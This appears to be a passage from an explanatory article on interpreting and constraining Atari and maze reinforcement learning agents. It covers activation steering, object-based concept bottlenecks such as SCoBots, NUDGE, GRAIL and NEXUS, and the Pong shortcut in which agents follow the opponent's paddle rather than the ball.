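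Changing a single activation out of 32,768 was often enough to send the agent to a chosen part of the maze, even when the real cheese was elsewhere. Mini and colleagues calculated the agent's average probability per step of walking straight to the target. In 13-by-13 mazes, it was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Over a ten-step path, that gives the agent about a 1% and a 3% chance, respectively, of making no detour or pause. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

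Subtracting a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze, made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away.

These interventions are much better evidence about a goal than a label or an attribution, because they change where the agent goes, but they still don't reveal the whole goal. Someone who found only the 11 channels could have shown that the agent seeks cheese without learning that it also seeks the corner. Mini and colleagues knew to look for both because they had watched the agent in mazes where the cheese and the corner were in different directions.

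## Can an agent be made to decide from named objects?

The methods described so far are attempts to work out what a trained pixel network responds to. Some researchers instead restrict what the agent can see. A program turns each frame into a list of named objects, and a set of formulas computes relations between them, such as the distance from the paddle to the ball. The policy receives only these numbers. This design is a concept bottleneck, a layer of human-named quantities through which all information must pass before the agent chooses an action.

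### Objects from memory or from the screen

Most of this work gets its objects from OCAtari (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023), which has two methods for finding the objects in a game. It lists each object's category, position, size and colour, plus details such as orientation or an oxygen level where a game needs them.

The vision method searches for known colours in the parts of the screen where an object can appear. In Pong, the opponent's paddle has the same colour as the score, so the program looks for the paddle only inside the court. The memory method reads positions from the console's 128 bytes. To find out what each byte means, the researchers recorded games, correlated the objects' positions with every byte, and changed bytes to see what moved on the screen. The memory method is about 50 times faster than the vision method. At publication, it worked for 44 games and the vision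 method for 46.

To check the memory method, the researchers compared it with the vision method and counted an object as found if its centre was within 5 pixels. The F1 score is high only if a method misses few objects and reports few false ones. Over seven games, the memory method averaged 93.9%, while two neural detectors trained without labels, SPACE and SPOC, averaged 31.5% and 77.3%. SPOC did slightly better than the memory method in Ms. Pac-Man but scored only 40.2% in Tennis.

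The 93.9% figure measures agreement between two hand-written programs, so it isn't quite an error rate. Some of the disagreements come from objects that blink or overlap, which the memory method can still locate. An agent that uses this method therefore sometimes receives information that the screen doesn't show. Neither method lists the background, so both omit the maze in Ms. Pac-Man.

### From objects to a decision tree

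Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents on these lists in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their successive concept bottleneck agents (SCoBots) choose an action $a_t$ from a frame $s_t$ in three steps:

$$s_t \xrightarrow{\;\omega\;} \Omega_t \xrightarrow{\;\mu\;} \Gamma_t \xrightarrow{\;\rho\;} a_t$$

The extractor $\omega$ produces the list of objects $\Omega_t$. The experiments used OCAtari as the extractor, so the agents didn't have to learn to detect objects. In Pong, the current and previous positions of the ball and two paddles come to 12 numbers, compared with the 28,224 inputs of a DQN.

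The relation functions $\mu$ then compute the relational concepts $\Gamma_t$, such as distances, speeds and the point where one object will cross another's path. If the paddle is at height 100 and the ball has moved from (116, 78) to (120, 80), the vertical distance between them is 20 pixels and the ball's velocity is (4, 2). People write these functions in advance and can delete any object, property or relation they consider irrelevant.

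The action selector $\rho$ starts as a small network with two layers of 64 units, trained with PPO. Its inputs are named, but its calculations are still opaque, so another algorithm distils it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. Because the tree only approximates the network, its tests fully explain the play only when the tree itself chooses the actions.

### One Pong decision

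Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) print a whole SCoBots tree for Pong in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*. The tree uses rescaled positions instead of pixels, with heights measured from the top of the screen, so a smaller number means a higher position.

Suppose the ball has moved from 0.5 to 0.7 horizontally, towards the agent, and its height is −0.6. The agent's paddle is above it at −1.5, and the opponent's paddle was at 0.1 one step earlier. The decision takes three tests:

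1. Was the ball's previous horizontal position at most 1.24? It was 0.5, so yes.
2. Is the ball's height minus the opponent's previous height at most −0.41? It is −0.7, so yes.
3. Did the ball move right by at most 0.09? It moved 0.2, so no.

The result is "right", which in Atari Pong moves the paddle up. None of the three tests involves the agent's own paddle, which is already above the ball and now moves further away from it.

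Suppose the opponent were level with the ball, at −0.6, and everything else were the same. The second test would fail, and the tree would then compare the agent's paddle with the ball. The result would be "left", which moves the paddle down towards the ball, so changing only the opponent's position reverses the action.

The second test probably works well in ordinary play. The opponent follows the ball with a short delay, so a ball far above the opponent's previous position is usually rising.

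This tree is hard to read even though its inputs are named. It has 31 tests and 32 endpoints. Four of the tests make no difference, because both answers lead to the same action. Five use the difference between a horizontal and a vertical position, such as the ball's horizontal position minus the opponent's vertical position, which has no obvious meaning.

### The opponent's paddle

Delfosse and colleagues discovered the Pong shortcut by reading such a tree. In one state, the decision depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles, which shouldn't matter for returning the ball. They then let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, compared the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle in every tenth frame, and found a correlation of 99.6%. They suggest that an agent might prefer to follow the paddle because the ball sometimes flickers.

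To confirm that the agents depended on seeing the opponent, researchers made it invisible while it continued to play. SCoBots and pixel-based PPO agents trained on normal Pong fell to about the level of random play, as did a DQN.

Delfosse and colleagues say this result calls into question the faithfulness of saliency maps, which had highlighted the ball and both paddles. That seems too harsh, because the agents did depend on the opponent. The tree also showed, at least for the object-based agent, how the opponent's position affected the move.

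The remedy was to delete the opponent from the list of objects and retrain the agent. The new agent played well whether or not the opponent was visible, and scored 17.5 in normal Pong, compared with 17.2 for the agent that could use the opponent. An extra reward for keeping the paddle close to the ball also produced agents that didn't rely on the opponent. It made learning easier too, because a beginner's average wait for a winning shot fell from about 2,230 steps to 820.

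### Scores against pixel agents

Delfosse and colleagues trained agents on nine games for 20 million frames each. For the "guided" agents, they removed concepts they thought unimportant and in some games added rewards.

| Game | Pixel agent | SCoBots | Guided SCoBots | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 102.2 | 106.6 | 137.4 | 160.7 |
| Boxing | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 | 4.3 |
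| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 | −8.3 |

The bottleneck evidently didn't reduce performance much in these games, but the comparison favours the object-based agents. They received positions from the console's memory, while the pixel agents had to learn to interpret the screen within a tenth of the usual 200 million frames. The same pixel algorithm scored 13,297 in Kangaroo and 10,433 in Asterix under older settings without sticky actions. The researchers also left out games like Ms. Pac-Man, where the agent needs information about the maze.

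Guidance can also go wrong. It made the Boxing agent worse. In Skiing, the researchers first added a reward for approaching the flags, but the resulting agent stopped between them, so they had to add a reward for speed.

In the HackAtari comparison by Blüml and colleagues, SCoBots also handled altered games better than the other agents, but still lost about 20% of their performance overall.

### Masks instead of names

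An agent might avoid the shortcut without any symbolic description of the game. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, left the convolutional network in place and hid the background from it. They tried four kinds of mask:

- Object masks keep the objects' own pixels and black out the rest.
- Binary masks replace each object with a white box.
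- Class masks give each type of object its own shade.
- Planes put each type of object in a separate image.

They trained PPO agents on these images, on ordinary pixels, and on a plain list of object properties. They then tested the agents in Pong against a "lazy" opponent, which stops moving after hitting the ball, and against a hidden one.

| Version of Pong | Pixels | Object masks | Binary masks | Class masks | Planes | Property list |
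|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Lazy opponent | −4.4 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 8.3 | 12.4 | −21.0 |
| Hidden opponent | not given | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −20.9 |

The agent with the property list lost every point against the lazy opponent. Giving an agent named quantities evidently doesn't stop it from using the wrong one, and may even make the shortcut easier to learn. The researchers' explanation is that a convolutional network favours relations between nearby objects, and the ball is near the agent's paddle when the agent has to hit it. In a list, the opponent's vertical position is as easy to use as the ball's.

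The result also helps interpret the hidden-opponent test. The masked agents had never seen Pong without an opponent either, yet they scored 21, so an unfamiliar empty space isn't enough to make every agent fail.

The evidence comes from three training runs per input, and the lazy-opponent scores for binary masks and planes ranged from about −2 to 20. The benefit was also inconsistent in other games. Masked agents handled colour changes well but performed much worse when the cars in Freeway behaved differently.

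Deciding what counts as an object can cause a failure. The masks hide the river in Riverraid, but the masked agents still scored about 8,000, as high as a pixel agent that could see it. When the researchers straightened the river, the pixel agent scored 6,689 and the masked agents scored between 2,705 and 2,932. The masked agents had presumably memorized the river's original course. Masks also limit what an agent can use without making its network easier to interpret.

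### Policies written as rules

A logic-based policy replaces the tree with if-then rules. *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Shindo and colleagues, 2023) presents NUDGE, which uses a trained neural policy to guide the search for useful rules, then adjusts a weight for each rule by actor-critic training. One of its Seaquest rules is to fire left if the submarine faces left and a visible enemy is to its left at the same depth.

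The Seaquest policy has 16 rules with 46 conditions in total. Each rule is clear by itself, but the rules don't always determine the action. The rules for dodging up and down from a nearby enemy have exactly the same conditions, so whether the submarine goes up or down depends on the learned weights.

Formulas have a similar problem. Emunds and colleagues also print a Pong policy from INSIGHT, a 2024 method that computes a score for each action from a polynomial. One of the two formulas for "up" doesn't contain the ball. The ball can still affect whether the agent moves up, because the action depends on how the scores compare and the formulas for "down" do contain the ball.

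NUDGE can only match a neural policy if people supply enough conditions to express what that policy does. They also have to define each condition, and the right definition varies between games. In Kangaroo, "left of the ladder" should also require being on the same platform, while in Seaquest a diver can be to the left at any depth.

In *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026), the agent learns these definitions. Each relation is a small network that takes the horizontal and vertical offsets between two objects and outputs a number between 0 and 1. A language model writes a rough definition, and training rewards the network both for matching that definition and for improving the game score.

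In a version of Kangaroo without enemies, agents with learned definitions scored up to 3,625, close to the 3,683 scored with expert-written definitions. Agents that used the language model's definitions unchanged scored at most 1,112, and those that learned without them scored 1,280. In the full game, where a neural policy shares control with the rules, the best GRAIL agent had the highest score (8,155) but reached the joey 0.79 times per game, compared with 3.48 times with the expert definitions.

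When concept definitions are learned, a concept's name can misdescribe what its network detects, a problem that concept bottlenecks were supposed to solve. Some networks for "left of the ladder" also responded to places beside a ladder on a different platform, typically when training gave little weight to the language model's definition. Someone reading the rule "go right if left of a ladder" would then misunderstand the agent, just as the label on a CoinRun feature can mislead a reader.

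### Shorter rules, with networks underneath

Emunds and colleagues consider policies like NUDGE's too long to be useful. Their system, NEXUS, uses rules only to choose between skills, and a separate neural network carries out each skill. The rules for Seaquest are short: surface if oxygen is low or all divers are on board, otherwise fight if an enemy is close, otherwise rescue a diver if there is one, and otherwise fight.

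If every outcome is equally likely, reaching a decision takes an average of 3 checks in NEXUS and 23.56 in NUDGE. But NUDGE's rules choose the submarine's movements, while NEXUS leaves those to the networks. Much of the complexity has moved into those networks, where nobody can read it. NEXUS's rules show why the submarine is trying to surface, but not why it turned left on the way. Emunds and colleagues acknowledge this limit and haven't yet tested whether people understand the agents better.

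The rules seem to affect how the agents generalize. When the researchers removed all enemies from Seaquest, agents with rules rescued more divers, presumably because the rules no longer triggered fighting. In Kangaroo without threats, the version with fixed rules performed worse, while a version in which a learned Q-value chooses among the permitted skills still performed well. A language model wrote the rules and the skills' rewards from the game manual, but people had to check and adjust them.

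### A different agent

Outside Atari, there is no console memory to read, so a detector has to find the objects. If it mistakes part of the score for the ball, the path through the tree will still look sensible, because the tree uses the detected position without checking it. Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, built the first SCoBots with trained object detectors, which learned without labels. Two years later, NEXUS still received its objects directly from the game.

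A concept bottleneck also can't explain an existing pixel agent. It produces a new agent, trained separately on different inputs, which may play differently and for different reasons. The Pong agent without access to the opponent shows that the game can be played without that information, but not how a particular DQN plays it. The tree was still useful for studying the DQN because it suggested hiding the opponent, a test that works on any agent.
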